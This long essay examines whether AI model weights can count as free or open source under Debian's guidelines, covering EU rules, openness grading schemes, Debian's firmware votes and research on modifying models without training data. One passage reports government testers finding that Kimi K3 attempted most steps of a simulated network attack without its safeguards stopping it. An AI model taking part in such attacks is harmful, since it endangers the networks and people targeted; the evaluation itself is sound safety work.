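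Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues point out in *MusGO* (2025) that the list of things to publish does not mention training data. The EU separately requires a summary of that data from every provider, open or not. This requirement is much weaker than the Open Source AI Definition's requirement for data information. A patient might learn from a summary that a model was trained on hospital correspondence, but probably not whether a particular letter was included.

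Llama is a fairly easy case. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) says that the EU does not recognise Llama 2 as open source, and Llama 4 probably could not qualify either, because Meta withholds rights from European companies. OpenRAIL's status is less clear from the Act's wording, because Article 53 requires a licence that allows "usage" but does not repeat Debian's rule that the licence must allow every field of use.

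Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository is the provider, and the repository's host is not. Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the Commission's rough test is whether it used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A technician who fine-tuned a language model on a few hundred letters would use far less than that. Someone who exceeded the threshold would have to summarise only the new data.

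The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The open-source exemption appears to have survived intact, since another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard (2026), does not include it in its list of key changes. Negotiators also kept the original enforcement date of 2 August 2026 for the transparency and copyright duties, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

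The exemption is narrow for Debian's purposes because it covers only general-purpose models. The Act therefore doesn't determine whether a spam filter or a program that reads scanned pages is open source, whereas Debian's guidelines apply to any file in the archive.

### Grading each part of a release

All the definitions so far give a model a label. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework instead begins with an inventory. It divides a model into components of code, data and documentation, and then grades the model by which of these the developer has released under open licences, as Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, explain. There are 17 components and three classes:

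- Class III, *Open Model*, is the lowest. It covers the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation.
- Class II, *Open Tooling*, adds the code for training, testing and running the model.
- Class I, *Open Science*, adds the training data and a full account of the research.

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its training methods but did not disclose the training data, so R1 is in Class III. A spam filter released with everything except the emails it was trained on would be in Class II. The hospital would learn more from these classes than from a simple pass or fail, because it could see whether it would get the training program.

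Grading takes a lot of work, however. Batlle-Roca and colleagues created MusGO by adapting another graded scheme to models that generate music, and used it to assess 16 of them in 13 categories. One researcher assessed each model, two others checked the result, and they discussed any disagreements. Training data was the least open category, and only one model, Stable Audio Open, was fully open in this category.

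The researchers had first asked 110 people connected with music technology research how much each category mattered. Training data, code and weights all got a median score of five out of five. But only 67% fully agreed with the proposed standard for open training data, compared with 79% for weights. The respondents were mostly male academics in Europe and North America, so they don't represent everyone who uses such models. Still, the survey suggests that people who agree that training data matter can disagree about what a developer should have to publish.

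A grade also leaves its users to decide which models to accept. Debian either puts a package in main or does not. If it adopted the framework, it would have to choose the class a model needs, and the dispute over training data would resume as a dispute over whether to require Class I or Class III.

### Does the label reward companies for withholding data?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects that the term "open-weight" gets companies nearly all the good press of open source without offering most of its benefits. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, he compares such a release to a cake without its recipe, because people can add icing but can't change the ingredients. A developer who suspects that a model would be safer without text from Reddit can't remove that text and retrain. A scientist can't check whether the model reasoned its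 way to an answer or copied it from the training data.

Smith and colleagues add that whoever defines "open" has power over what regulators and the public come to expect. If governments and customers accept open weights as a respectable category, companies have less reason to publish their data. The OWD's drafters say they want to take pressure off the definition of open source.

Johnston replies that companies were already calling these models open source. In Open Source Alliance's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”* (2025), Johnston argues that an accurate label for open weights protects the term "open source". The analyst firm RedMonk argues similarly in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* that if companies that want to be seen as open can use a separate term, missing data and restrictions on use won't dilute the meaning of "open source".

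Marcus and Johnston agree more than they may seem to, since both want people to stop calling these models open source. Marcus's complaint about prestige is most convincing against definitions based on access, which let Meta call Llama "open" despite its licence. Llama would not count as "open" under the OWD, and the G7 does not use the word for models like it.

The worry about lower standards is harder to answer. Under the AI Act, a company that publishes its weights but not its data can get the same exemption as one that publishes both. RedMonk looked at 40 downloadable models and found that none met the G7's standard for open source AI, so perhaps few companies were going to publish their data anyway. But they might have published it if governments had made that a condition of the exemption.

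### Debian's guidelines without the source code rule

Several of these definitions turn out to be Debian's guidelines with guideline 2 removed or replaced.

| Definition | Debian's licence guidelines | What replaces source code | Is it the DFSG without guideline 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Weight Definition | Keeps them, without the patch option | Usable weights | Yes, almost word for word |
| Meeker's proposal | Keeps free use and non-discrimination | Weights; Meeker saw disclosure as the hard question | Yes, in aim |
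| G7, Open Weights AI | Requires an open source licence | Weights and the code to run them, free of charge | Yes, with running code added |
| Model Openness Framework, Class III | Requires open licences | Weights, architecture and documentation | Close, with documentation added |
| EU AI Act exemption | Requires four rights | Weights and information about architecture and use | Partly |
| International AI Safety Report | Ignores them | Downloadable weights | No |

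The guidelines can therefore supply most of a definition of open weights, provided that "open" refers to the licence. Such a definition also separates models that people use. Half of RedMonk's 40 models had an approved open source licence. None of the 40 would have passed a test that also required the training data. RedMonk knew of models that might pass such a test, including Olmo and Pythia, but left them out because it did not consider them competitive. With a model that has an approved licence, the hospital can sort its mail, sell the result or change its line of work without asking anyone, but it still can't find out whose letters the model learned from.

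A new name would not get a model into Debian, though. Debian promises in its Social Contract that every component of the system will be free, and the Alliance itself says that open-weight models don't guarantee all four freedoms. FOSS Force suggested treating them like the packages in contrib. The comparison is awkward because a contrib package can't build or run without something from outside main, while a finished model runs without its training data. Under the current rules, a developer who accepted Johnston's view would have to put the spam filter in non-free, alongside software whose licence forbids changes.

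## The proposal to treat weights as Debian treats firmware

Debian's official installation media already include proprietary firmware as blobs, which are files that come without source. In 2025 several developers raised the idea of treating model weights similarly. The spam filter would still not count as free, but it would no longer be grouped with software whose licence forbids changes. The firmware arrangement took Debian four votes over sixteen years, and the developers never declared the firmware free.

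### Firmware without source, 2006 and 2008

In 2006 the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, contained device firmware without source code. The kernel was in main, where guideline 2 requires source. That October, as Debian was preparing to release Etch, its developers voted on the problem twice.

Don Armstrong wanted to settle the principle. According to Debian's record, his resolution would have applied guideline 2 to all "programmatic works" in main, whether they run on the computer's main processor or on a chip inside a device. It defined source as the form that the developer "would actually use for modification". For other works, such as pictures, Debian would only have recommended that authors provide that form. Armstrong also acknowledged that the original form of some works no longer exists, the problem that Hartman and Allbery argued over nineteen years later. The resolution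 lost to "further discussion" by 136 votes to 149. Passing it would not have settled the status of weights, because people could still disagree about whether a file of learned numbers is a programmatic work.

The other vote was about the kernel. Josselin Mouette proposed an exception to guideline 2 for firmware in the kernel packages, lasting as long as there was no other technical way to run Debian on the devices concerned. According to Debian, 199 voters preferred this to further discussion and 111 did not, well short of the three-to-one majority needed for an exception to the guidelines. The winning text, by Frederik Schueler, passed by 271 to 42. It gave priority to releasing Etch on time and made the removal of sourceless firmware a "best-effort process". Until the removal was finished, Debian would ship the firmware if this was legal and the firmware had a free licence.

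Two years later, developers had dealt with most of the old cases, but new ones had turned up in the kernel, and Debian held another vote before its next release, Lenny. Robert Millan's proposal to delay Lenny until the system was completely free lost to further discussion by 117 to 226. Another option would have let Debian ship Lenny with proprietary firmware wherever the law allowed. It beat further discussion by 224 to 129, but it also needed a three-to-one majority, so it failed.

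The winner, "Assume blobs comply with GPL unless proven otherwise", had the same text plus the condition that the firmware must come under a free licence. It needed only a simple majority and got 191 votes to 160. In a direct comparison, voters preferred the version without the condition by 171 to 105. Linux Pro Magazine's *Votes Are in* reported that the Project Secretary, Manoj Srivastava, who had proposed the winning text, resigned during the row over the ballot.

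The title of the winning option is the closest Debian has come to calling such firmware free. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a program to provide its source, so assuming that a blob complies means assuming, until somebody proves otherwise, that nobody is holding back a better form of it. Hartman's view of weights is similar. But the developers adopted the assumption for one release, and in the same text they still called the firmware "sourceless" and promised to keep trying to remove it. When several people asked what the result meant, the acting Secretary, Garbee (2009), answered in *Results of the Lenny release GR* only that Lenny could go ahead with the kernel packages already in the archive.

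Peter Palfrader's option would have permanently allowed firmware without source, provided it met the guidelines' other requirements. It defined firmware as data loaded into a hardware component to make it work, excluding code that runs on the computer's main processor. Allbery was one of the sponsors. The option beat further discussion by 180 votes to 169, far short of the three-to-one majority it needed.

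### McIntyre's case for an exception

By 2022, Debian kept non-free firmware in the non-free area and off its official installation media. That April, Steve McIntyre, who worked on the installation media, called the arrangement "a mess" on the blog where *Firmware vote result* (2022) later appeared.

Manufacturers once built the firmware into each device. Many now fit less memory, which saves a few cents, and leave the operating system to load the firmware each time the device starts. This also lets them finish the firmware after the hardware and fix bugs later. Around 2012, McIntyre wrote, most computers needed firmware loaded this way only for Wi-Fi, and a user could plug in a network cable instead. By 2022, many graphics cards, some wired network cards and the sound hardware in common Intel laptops needed it too. Without it, someone installing Debian on a new laptop might have no network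 and no usable display, and a blind user would not hear the installer's spoken prompts.

Debian's volunteers built a second, unofficial set of images that included the firmware. Testing two sets took more work, and users had trouble finding the second. McIntyre also worried that these images would lead more people to use non-free software in general, "believing that it's all part of Debian". A person who needed one file for a Wi-Fi card might end up with the whole non-free area enabled.

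McIntyre therefore proposed moving the firmware into its own area and allowing only that area onto the official media. The proposal rests partly on free software principles, since a narrow exception gives users less proprietary software than a broad one. McIntyre also argued that sharing software freedom "comes with a responsibility to also make our software useful". People who can't install Debian don't get the free software in it.

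McIntyre admitted that firmware is hard to define exactly. Debian usually goes by where the code runs and whether it is visible to the operating system. That rule is awkward for microcode, the updates Intel and AMD issue for the main processor itself.

### The vote of 2022

McIntyre's proposal led to a ballot with six options. The first two columns of figures in the table, taken from Debian's official results, show the votes for and against each option in a direct comparison.

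| Option and proposer | Against "none of the above" | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One installer, with non-free firmware (McIntyre) | 264–91 | 72–229 |
| 2. Recommend an installer with the firmware, and keep the free one (Gunnar Wolf) | 291–63 | 121–219 |
| 3. Allow non-free installers beside the free one, clearly identified (Bart Martens) | 306–51 | 127–229 |
| 4. No non-free software in any official image (Simon Josefsson) | 135–197 | 74–279 |
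| 5. As option 1, and amend the Social Contract (Allbery) | 289–63 | the winner |
| 6. As option 5, but keep a free installer as well (Holger Levsen) | 311–42 | 163–169 |

Options 5 and 6 needed a three-to-one majority because they changed the Social Contract, and both got it. Both added the same sentence to the end of the fifth article, which deals with works that fail the guidelines. Under that sentence, official media "may include firmware that is otherwise not part of the Debian system", so that people can use Debian on hardware that needs it. The guidelines did not change, and Debian still classes the firmware it ships as non-free.

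The developers disagreed much less about including firmware than about dropping the free installer. Option 6 had the most support against "none of the above", yet lost to option 5 by six votes. Commenting on the results, Ian Jackson thought that both might have lost to an option nobody had proposed, which would have amended the contract and recommended the installer with firmware. He suggested that Debian help anyone who wanted to make an unofficial free installer, and perhaps link to it.

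Some developers cared less about the installer than about keeping Debian's actions consistent with its promises. Gunnar Wolf (2022) ranked McIntyre's original option below "none of the above" because he feared that the Secretary might have to declare the vote invalid if that option won without a change to the contract. McIntyre had also come to support the amendment, and in *Firmware again* (2022) he put Allbery's option first.

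Proposals to waive the source requirement fell short of a three-to-one majority in 2006 and 2008, while Allbery's amendment won more than four to one in 2022. Changes in hardware may be enough to explain the difference, but the proposals also differed. Mouette and Palfrader wanted to allow firmware without source inside the Debian system, whereas Allbery kept the source requirement and let Debian ship firmware from outside the system. Developers may be more willing to ship non-free firmware than to change their definition of free software.

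### The conditions

The resolution also set out how Debian would handle the firmware:

- The firmware stays in its own area, non-free-firmware, and the media include nothing else that is non-free.
- The installer normally enables it only where it finds that the hardware needs it.
- Users can switch it off when the computer starts, "where possible".
- The installer tells users which firmware it has loaded, free or not, and saves the list on the new system.
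- If the hardware needs non-free firmware, the installer also turns on the non-free-firmware area, so that the user gets security updates and other important fixes.

McIntyre had asked from the start for the notice and the switch, which let users find out what was loaded and refuse it.

The switch did not work for everyone. A commenter on Josefsson's blog, who had used Debian for more than ten years, reported finding 29 non-free components on a system installed from a Debian 12 live image, which lets people try Debian without installing it. Reinstalling with the switch set to "never" left the same 29 in place. The switch did block them on the ordinary installation DVD, but it also blocked free firmware, and the user's Wi-Fi stopped working. This is one person's account of one release, but it suggests that the protections in such an exception depend on somebody building and testing them.

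### The case against proprietary firmware

Josefsson drafted option 4 because the early proposals "would make Debian less of a free software operating system". The option would have kept non-free software out of every official image, but others would have been welcome to build images that contained it. Roeckx (2022), in *Changing how we handle non-free firmware*, objected that this was one interpretation of the Social Contract and that it would be better to amend the contract so that it needed no interpretation. Roeckx thought the draft could allow Debian to install non-free software by default if users had a way to avoid it, the opposite of what Josefsson wanted.

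In *Possible draft non-free firmware option with SC change* (2022), Allbery agreed with Josefsson that McIntyre's first plan conflicted with the contract, and therefore proposed amending it. Allbery thought the two of them saw the purpose of Debian in "radically different ways".

After the vote, Josefsson (2023) stopped using Debian on personal machines and moved to Trisquel and Guix, two systems without non-free firmware. Josefsson objected that the standard installer now contained non-free software, with no official image for people who didn't want it. Josefsson also feared that the same arguments would lead to further exceptions, such as for non-free boot software or copy protection in web browsers. Josefsson had no great objection to the separate area. Debian had hosted non-free packages for decades, and Josefsson thought this had helped the project survive by keeping it relevant to people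 on both sides.

Defenders of the exception often point out that a computer is full of proprietary firmware anyway, much of it built into the chips, so it seems arbitrary to reject the same code when it arrives as a file. Alexandre Oliva replies in *The Blob Fallacy* that the two cases differ in how much control the supplier keeps. The user has no real control over the firmware in either case, but the supplier loses most of its control over built-in firmware once it has sold the device, because changing it would mean persuading the owner to take the device to a repair shop. If the operating system loads the firmware, the supplier can change how the device behaves by persuading the system's distributors to pass on a new version.

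On this view, the security updates that Debian promised are a risk as well as a benefit. An update may fix a hole and also remove a feature that people relied on, and without source nobody can apply one change without the other. Oliva concedes that a blob the user installs is less dangerous than a device its maker can alter over the internet. Debian's volunteers must also accept each new version, although they can't read it either. Oliva advises people to reject devices containing software that the supplier can modify but the owner cannot. That is little help to people who already own the laptop, who were McIntyre's main concern.

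Josefsson refers readers to the Free Software Foundation for the fuller argument. The Foundation's GNU Project publishes guidelines for free systems, with a section on non-free firmware, and Trisquel and Guix follow them. One commenter on Josefsson's post went further, arguing that a system respects its users' freedom only if it offers nothing non-free on its servers. By that standard, Debian's non-free area was already a mistake in 1997, and a separate area for weights would be another.

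After Debian stopped making images without non-free software, Josefsson produced unofficial ones. He describes them in *Introducing the Debian Libre Live Images* and reports installing them on several laptops. But in a post on a later release, he admits that some machines are "crippled" without non-free files, usually in their graphics or Wi-Fi, and tells their owners to complain to the manufacturer. So people can still run Debian without these files if they choose their hardware carefully, but McIntyre was right that many ordinary computers need them.

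### A separate area for weights

Helmut Grohne was the first in the 2025 debate to draw a detailed comparison with firmware. In a reply to Zhou in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Grohne suggested considering practical effects before principles. Debian's main area already contained trained networks for text recognition, speech synthesis, board games and image recognition, without their training data. Grohne thought nearly everyone wanted these somewhere in Debian, even if some did not belong in main. Under Zhou's rule, many would probably have to move to non-free, and Debian's accessibility features might stop working for anyone who had not enabled that area. A blind user would then depend on a non-free file, as in McIntyre's example.

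Grohne then recalled that one of the main reasons for separating firmware from the rest of non-free was that firmware does not usually run on the main processor. Grohne thought weights were "a bit similar". The program that uses a model is often free, and only the weights lack source in the strict sense. They affect the result of the calculation, but typically can't make the computer carry out arbitrary instructions. Tampered weights in a spam filter might let certain messages through, but they could not ordinarily delete files. Grohne called weights "somewhat sandboxed", and thought the same was true to some extent of non-free documentation and other data. It is debatable whether weights are as well confined as firmware, but Grohne asked only that users be able to tell this limited kind of non-free work from other non-free work, perhaps by its place in the archive.

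The hospital's technician could enable an area that held only weights and install the filter from it, without also making every proprietary program in non-free available to the hospital's machines.

Allbery reached the same mechanism through different reasoning. Allbery did not think usefulness could justify putting models in main, just as it could not for the NVIDIA drivers. But if Debian decided models were too useful to leave out whatever their status, Allbery "would have expected" a mechanism similar to non-free-firmware, at least if there were many of them. Allbery wrote the 2022 amendment, so the remark is a good guide to its purpose. Allbery thinks free software principles and convenience often conflict, and that Debian may shift the balance between them as long as it doesn't call the result free.

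In the same discussion, however, Allbery saw no need for Debian to host non-open data, since people can already get it elsewhere and use it on a Debian computer. Clint Adams, who had proposed the Disney example, answered the suggestion of a new mechanism with "Maybe that is what we should be doing; I'm not sure."

Hartman was more enthusiastic but had two wishes, which Mahinovs quotes in *Archive section for open source models*. One was for the section to have a name that did not imply criticism of its users. Hartman felt that the Social Contract and the word "non-free" together imply that using such software is a regrettable necessity. Debian even has, or had, a program called vrms that encourages people to use only free software. Hartman could accept that a good spam filter might never count as free, but not that Debian should disapprove of people for wanting one. In *Draft*, Hartman was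 equally willing to widen the definition of contrib, which would have made a new name unnecessary.

Hartman also wanted programs in main to be able to fetch their models from Debian. A Debian package can "recommend" other packages, which users normally get along with it, but packages in main may not recommend anything outside main. Hartman wanted to relax that rule so that users who install a mail program could get a trained spam filter with it. In a reply to Zacchiroli in the discussion with Allbery, Hartman described taking a full copy of the Debian archive to places without internet access and getting nearly everything to work. A program that downloads its model from a company's website on first use would fail there. It might also fail years later with internet access, if the company had moved the file.

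Neither Grohne's wish nor Hartman's follows from the way Debian treats firmware. The firmware area still has "non-free" in its name, and the 2022 resolution made an exception for the installer to use it but did not let packages in main recommend its contents. Grohne asked for less than the firmware exception: a separate area for weights, which would be kept off the installation media. Hartman wanted models to have a more respectable status than firmware has ever had.

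Glaser wanted the opposite rule, and the first version of the counter-proposal barred models from non-free-firmware. In *[RFC] Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Glaser explained that firmware makes a device usable, while a model is part of the computer's main work and runs on its processor or graphics card at the request of the user or a program acting for the user. Allbery had already asked in *[RFC] Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* how anyone could enforce the ban. Debian doesn't know what is inside a proprietary blob, and Allbery expected that at least one would eventually contain a model.

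Josefsson, who had offered to sponsor Glaser's text, raised the same difficulty in *[RFC] Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* and gave examples. The firmware for a future chip with a built-in camera might include a face-recognition model, and the firmware for a fingerprint reader might also include a model. Glaser was willing to tolerate a model inside a blob if only the device used it. Glaser dropped the explicit ban in *[RFCv2] Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*. Under the current rules, Debian may therefore ship some models as firmware on its official media without anyone having decided that it should.

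Nobody seems to have turned the idea of a separate archive area into a ballot option. Debian (2025) lists 209 messages on its voting list in May 2025, including several drafts and counter-drafts about whether models are free, but the separate area has only been discussed in a thread. Debian's Policy Manual still lists no area for models. Creating one might be fairly easy, since two options in 2022 relied on the new firmware area and needed only a simple majority. Putting weights on the official installation media would be harder, because the sentence Allbery added to the Social Contract covers only firmware that hardware requires. Supporters would probably have to amend the contract again.

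## What can be changed and studied with weights alone

Zhou and Hartman disagree about facts as well as the meaning of "source code". Zhou thinks people can make only limited changes to a model without its training data and training program. Hartman thinks people often prefer to start from the weights. Researchers have since tried all the deeper changes that Zhou listed, in several cases on models whose makers never published the data.

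### Everyday changes

Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to change a finished model, and the hospital's technician did it with 300 emails. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so people often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. One layer of a language model might contain a square table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

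W′ = W + BA

If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

Continued pretraining trains a model on more ordinary text, such as medical journals. It has typically taken 10 to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis, used as few as 1.3 million by first generating many rewordings and elaborations of the same documents.

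Merging combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them. Two hospitals that had each fine-tuned the spam filter could average their weights for each word and share the result without exchanging any mail. Quantising stores each weight less precisely, for example as 0.2 instead of 0.2137, so the model fits on a smaller computer.

None of these methods needs the original training data. The harder cases in Zhou's appendix on Debian's website are a new tokenizer, a longer context window, a different position encoding and a better architecture.

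### A new tokenizer

A language model contains a table with a row of numbers for every token its tokenizer can produce. A new tokenizer produces some tokens that have no row, so the model can't process them until somebody adds the missing rows.

One solution is distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) describes using it to move two small models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, to the tokenizer of the Chinese model Qwen2. The original model is the teacher, and a copy with the new tokenizer is the student. Both process the same text, and the student is trained to assign the same probabilities as the teacher to matching stretches of it. The training used about 0.6 billion tokens from a public set of instructions and answers.

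Llama's average score on seven tests fell from 59.3 to 58.6, and nearly all of the loss was on exam questions in Chinese. Gemma's fell from 58.0 to 55.1, with the largest drop in following instructions. Making the models read text one byte at a time lowered the averages more, to at best 53.5 for Llama and 51.3 for Gemma.

*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) gave the same Llama model Qwen 2's tokenizer by another method. The model came close to its old scores on several knowledge and reasoning tests but was worse at following instructions. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) skips the training by calculating the missing rows from existing ones, and its authors added the method to a public toolkit for merging models.

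Zhou's own example was a new tokenizer for a new language. The company Liquid AI made this change to a model with 8 billion weights, as Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, describe. The old tokenizer broke Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese into many small pieces, which made the model slow in those languages. The team kept nearly all of the 64,400 old tokens and added about 62,000. Each new token is a string that the old tokenizer would have split into N pieces, so the team started its row at the average of theirs:

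new row = (row₁ + row₂ + … + row_N) / N

The model's average test score fell by 5.8 points immediately after the change. The team trained only the new rows on 600 billion tokens, which recovered 4.8 points, and then trained the whole model on 400 billion more. The final model performed as well as before or better, and needed 2.4 times fewer tokens for Hindi and 4 times fewer for Thai.

The trillion tokens were about 3% of what the model had already learned from, but still far more than a volunteer project could afford to train on. The choice of text also mattered. When the team used mostly English in the second stage, the model got worse at writing answers, although its multiple-choice scores held up. Someone adding a language therefore needs a good mixture of text, including plenty in the new language, but doesn't need the model's original training text.

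### Longer texts and a new position encoding

Most language models have a position encoding, which indicates how far apart two tokens are. A model trained only on texts of 2,000 tokens usually does badly on longer ones, partly because the encoding produces values that did not occur in training.

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed the positional encoding from finished models and trained them a little more at their original text length. They started with SmolLM, which has 360 million weights and was trained on 600 billion tokens. It regained over 95% of its performance after fewer than 5 billion more tokens. With further training, it averaged 53.4 on six standard tests, compared with 53.1 before the change. It also found a number hidden in a long text 75% of the time, compared with 48% for the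 best of the usual methods for stretching the encoding and 0% for the unchanged SmolLM.

They then did the same to Meta's Llama 2 7B with 20 billion tokens, at most about 1% of its original training. Its average score on three long-document tasks rose from 20.0 to 26.1.

Gelberg and colleagues also compared changing a trained model with training a new one from scratch. They trained a model with half a billion weights on 14 billion tokens, then removed the encoding and trained it on 2 billion more. It matched a model that kept the encoding for all 16 billion tokens and beat one that never had it. In this case, starting from scratch would have taken more computation and given a worse result.

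The developers of a model with 120 billion weights later used the technique. According to *Reversible Foundations* (2026), the model's prediction error rose by about 0.12 nats but recovered quickly. They made the change before the final phase of training because they expected the model to adapt less easily afterwards. If they are right, developers who keep a copy of the unfinished weights have an advantage over the public, which usually gets only the finished ones. However, Gelberg and colleagues succeeded with finished models.

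Developers often extend the context window late in training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found that they typically start from a model that handles 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and train it on a mixture with 25–30% long texts. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the makers of Metis-1.6 trained two models further on 18 billion tokens of long documents. After this training, one of them, Praxis, found a hidden item in documents of 131,072 tokens 66% of the time, up from 18%. But on a broader set of long-text tasks, it scored 77% at 4,000 tokens and only 39% at 128,000. Its makers presumably had all their original data, so access to the data doesn't guarantee a good result.

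### A different architecture

The architecture is the hardest thing to change with weights alone, because the old weights may not fit the new design. The best-studied case concerns attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with all the earlier ones. The model has to store information about every earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the text. Linear attention replaces this stored information with a summary of fixed size, which saves memory but loses detail.

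Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, converted two models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. Each had 36 attention layers, and the researchers replaced 27 of them with linear ones. They then trained the converted model in three steps:

1. They adjusted the new layers separately until their output resembled that of the old layers, using 100 million tokens.
2. They trained the whole model to predict the same next tokens as the original, using 900 million tokens of public text.
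3. They let the converted model write its own text, 2 billion tokens of it, while the original model scored every token.

The third step, which trained the model on its own text, mattered most. A model trained only on text from other sources doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes, which build up in the fixed-size summary. After 400 million tokens of training in this step, the converted Qwen model solved 33% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with about 17% after equally long training on text from the datasets or the original model.

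Both converted models found hidden items in long texts as reliably as the originals, and at the longest lengths tested they needed about a quarter of the memory. But Qwen's average in mathematics fell from 81.1 to 67.6, and MiMo's from 77.3 to 72.2. On common-sense questions, Qwen kept only 87% of its original score and MiMo 94%. Earlier conversions had done much worse, including one that also started from Qwen3-4B and kept only 58% of its ability to find hidden items.

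According to *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025), converting a large model usually takes less than 1% of the resources used for pretraining. The methods are still developing. In November, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) examined which layers should keep full attention, whereas Raje and colleagues had simply kept it in every fourth layer.

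Most of these figures come from people testing their own methods. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, warn that researchers often choose which rivals to compare with and re-run the rivals' tests themselves. The reported losses relative to the original model are probably more reliable than the margins over other methods, although researchers also choose the tests. Most of the outsiders' experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights and may not work as well on a model a hundred times larger.

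### Some data or the original data

Every deeper change except the training-free tokenizer swap needed further training on some text, so Zhou is right that the model alone is usually not enough. But that doesn't mean people need the *original* data, so it matters which experimenters could have used that data.

| Change | Models | Text for further training | Could the team have used all the original data? |
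|---|---|---|---|
| New tokenizer | Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 | Public instructions and answers | No |
| Larger tokenizer | Liquid AI's 8B model | New mixture in many languages | Yes, as the developer |
| Position encoding removed | SmolLM | Educational web pages | Yes, the dataset is public |
| Position encoding removed | Llama 2 | 20 billion tokens | No |
| Longer context window | Metis-1.6 | Long documents | Yes, as the developer |
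| New attention layers | Qwen3, MiMo | Public text and the model's own output | No |

For every kind of change except a specially trained longer context window, at least one outside team succeeded without the original data. Outsiders didn't need the original training program either. Removing the position encoding also lengthened Llama 2's usable context. Zhou's claim about what people can modify is therefore too strong, at least for small language models.

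An existing model can often partly replace the original training data when people create a new model. In the LWN discussion *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, kleptog called a model "a suitable stand in for the original data", because people can use its weights to create new models. In distillation, for example, the original model supplies the right answers, and any reasonable text can supply the questions.

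But a model trained to imitate another can learn only what the other has learned. Suppose the technician who wants the spam filter to count pairs of words trains a new filter to imitate the old one on fresh mail. The old filter adds up scores for single words, so the new one would learn to score "free prize" as the sum of "free" and "prize". To do better, the technician would need emails that a person had labelled. New emails would do, but somebody would have to label thousands of them, and using the 50,000 the author already has would save that work.

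### How developers make new versions

Under Hartman's option, what counts as a model's source depends on how its own makers change it. In several recent cases, they started from existing weights. Smith and colleagues rejected retraining from scratch because it "discards the compute already invested". Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training. For bigger changes, developers do start from scratch. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and its predecessor K2.6 had one trillion, so Moonshot presumably didn't just continue training the old model.

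This supports Hartman's view of what programmers prefer, but the developers weren't working from the same weights as the public. Liquid AI had published a version of its model trained on 12 trillion tokens. For the new tokenizer, it started from an internal version trained on 35 trillion. Hartman's draft doesn't count published weights as source if the makers keep a better form private, and the unpublished checkpoint seems to be such a form. Publishing the checkpoint would fix this. If the company published the training data instead, other people would have to repeat the training, which would be expensive.

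### What people can learn by testing a model

People have a much stronger case for needing the training data when they want to study a model than when they want to change it. Still, anyone with the weights can learn a good deal by running as many tests as they like, without the developer's permission. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a company's network. According to NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. The testers learned this without K3's training datasets, which Moonshot had not released. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that the company published only its method for collecting them.

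Such tests show what a model does but not why. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that without the training data and the methods used after pretraining, outside researchers "cannot verify safety claims" or fully understand the reasons for a model's behaviour. They add that developers make important safety decisions when they choose the data, long before outsiders see the weights. In reply to kleptog on LWN, taladar made a related objection about modification, that even experts struggle to correct a particular fault in a model or find out why it behaved as it did. The experiments on tokenizers and attention don't answer this objection, because they changed how the models process text while trying to keep their behaviour the same.

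### Tracing what a model has learned

Researchers who have the training data can search it for the words of a model's answer to investigate where the answer came from. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing from many others, but it gives them a lead. The Olmo researchers whom Steen-James mentioned could go further, because they could change the data and observe the effect.

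Weights alone are better evidence of what was in the training data than of what wasn't. Suppose a patient with an unusual surname wants to know whether the spam filter learned from emails that mention it. Training moves a word's weight away from zero only when the word occurs in an email, so if the surname has a nonzero weight, at least one training email contained it. If the weight is zero, the surname may still have appeared, because the filter may have sorted every email containing it correctly and so never adjusted the weight.

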